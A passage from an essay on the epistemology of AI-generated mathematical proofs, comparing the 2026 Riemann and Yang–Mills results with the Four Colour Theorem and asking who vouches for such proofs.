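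The two cases do differ in how much people understood. Appel and Haken could explain why checking their configurations was enough, and only the checking was beyond a human reader. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end. That proof also fails Easwaran's test in practice, since no expert can become convinced by considering 17 million lines one by one.

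William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that the unease about the Four Colour Theorem came from people's wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubt about whether the theorem was true. Mathematicians responded similarly to the results of 2026. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, was excited that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to a Financial Times article cited in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same Financial Times article, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London stressed that mathematicians need to know why something is true, not only that it is.

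In a 2024 remark that Tanswell and Berg quote, Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, had imagined a different division of labour. Mathematicians would explain their proofs to a language model, which would formalise them in Lean as they went along so that a machine could check them. With the Riemann proof, people still have to work out the explanation. Nesterov notes that people already use computer programs they can't explain. A neural network can beat any grandmaster at chess, yet nobody can tell from its numbers what it has understood about a position.

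The loss of understanding is real, but understanding is separate from justification. Someone can know that a theorem is true without knowing why, as students do whenever they use a result whose proof they haven't studied. Tanswell and Berg say that handing proofs over to language models undermines both understanding and justification. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them about understanding. Their case about justification is strong against written proofs that nobody has checked, but weak against formal proofs of statements that people have read.

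### Who stands behind a proof

Whether or not the models were committed to these proofs, various people and organisations publicly vouched for different things about them.

| Who | What they vouched for | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge | His belief that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean code | His own description of parts of the argument |
| The Lean and Mathlib communities | That the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct | Why the hypothesis is true |
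| The five physicists | That OpenAI's model had proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem | The written proof |
| OpenAI, for its 722 manuscripts | Their release as "raw research data" | Whether every result without a Lean proof is correct |

The joint statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities "hereby certify" the result comes closest to a commitment in Brandom's sense. If someone found that all the checkers had shared a flaw, the communities would have to withdraw the certificate, and mathematicians who had relied on it could reasonably complain. They also gave the reasons that entitled them to certify the result by publishing which checks had passed. They didn't need to understand the proof to certify it, just as an auditor can certify accounts without being able to run the business.

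But this commitment covers less than an author's usually does. Mathematicians who publish a written proof should be able to explain or correct any line that readers question. The Riemann archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and if a reader asked why one of them was true, the communities could answer only that the kernels had accepted it. Alpöge warned that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense" and referred doubters to the Lean code. He plans to write the argument up properly, which would let him take on the rest of an author's responsibility.

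OpenAI's position on its manuscripts is less clear. It presented the collection as progress on open problems and withdrew papers when experts found errors, as an author committed to the results would. A company that releases raw data doesn't assert everything in it, but OpenAI can't fairly take credit for the correct results while treating the faulty ones as raw data. Buzzard complained in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

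The idea of assertion by proxy fits these cases better than it fits an ordinary chatbot answer, because an identifiable person or organisation decided to publish each result. It also explains why the proofs don't undermine the standing claim. When the manuscripts turned out to contain errors, OpenAI withdrew them, and nobody asked the model to. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reports that when she asked ChatGPT about one of the prominent results, it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Nobody took this for a retraction by OpenAI, although the company had made both ChatGPT and the model that produced the result.

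Defenders of the standing claim can say they would expect this, since only people and institutions did any vouching. Opponents can answer that it reflects current habits, which might change. Both are right about the facts, and more theorems wouldn't help either side, because they disagree about who has to answer for a proof, not about how good the proof is.

The Clay Institute now has to decide what an author must have done to deserve its prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and by early December the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize money.
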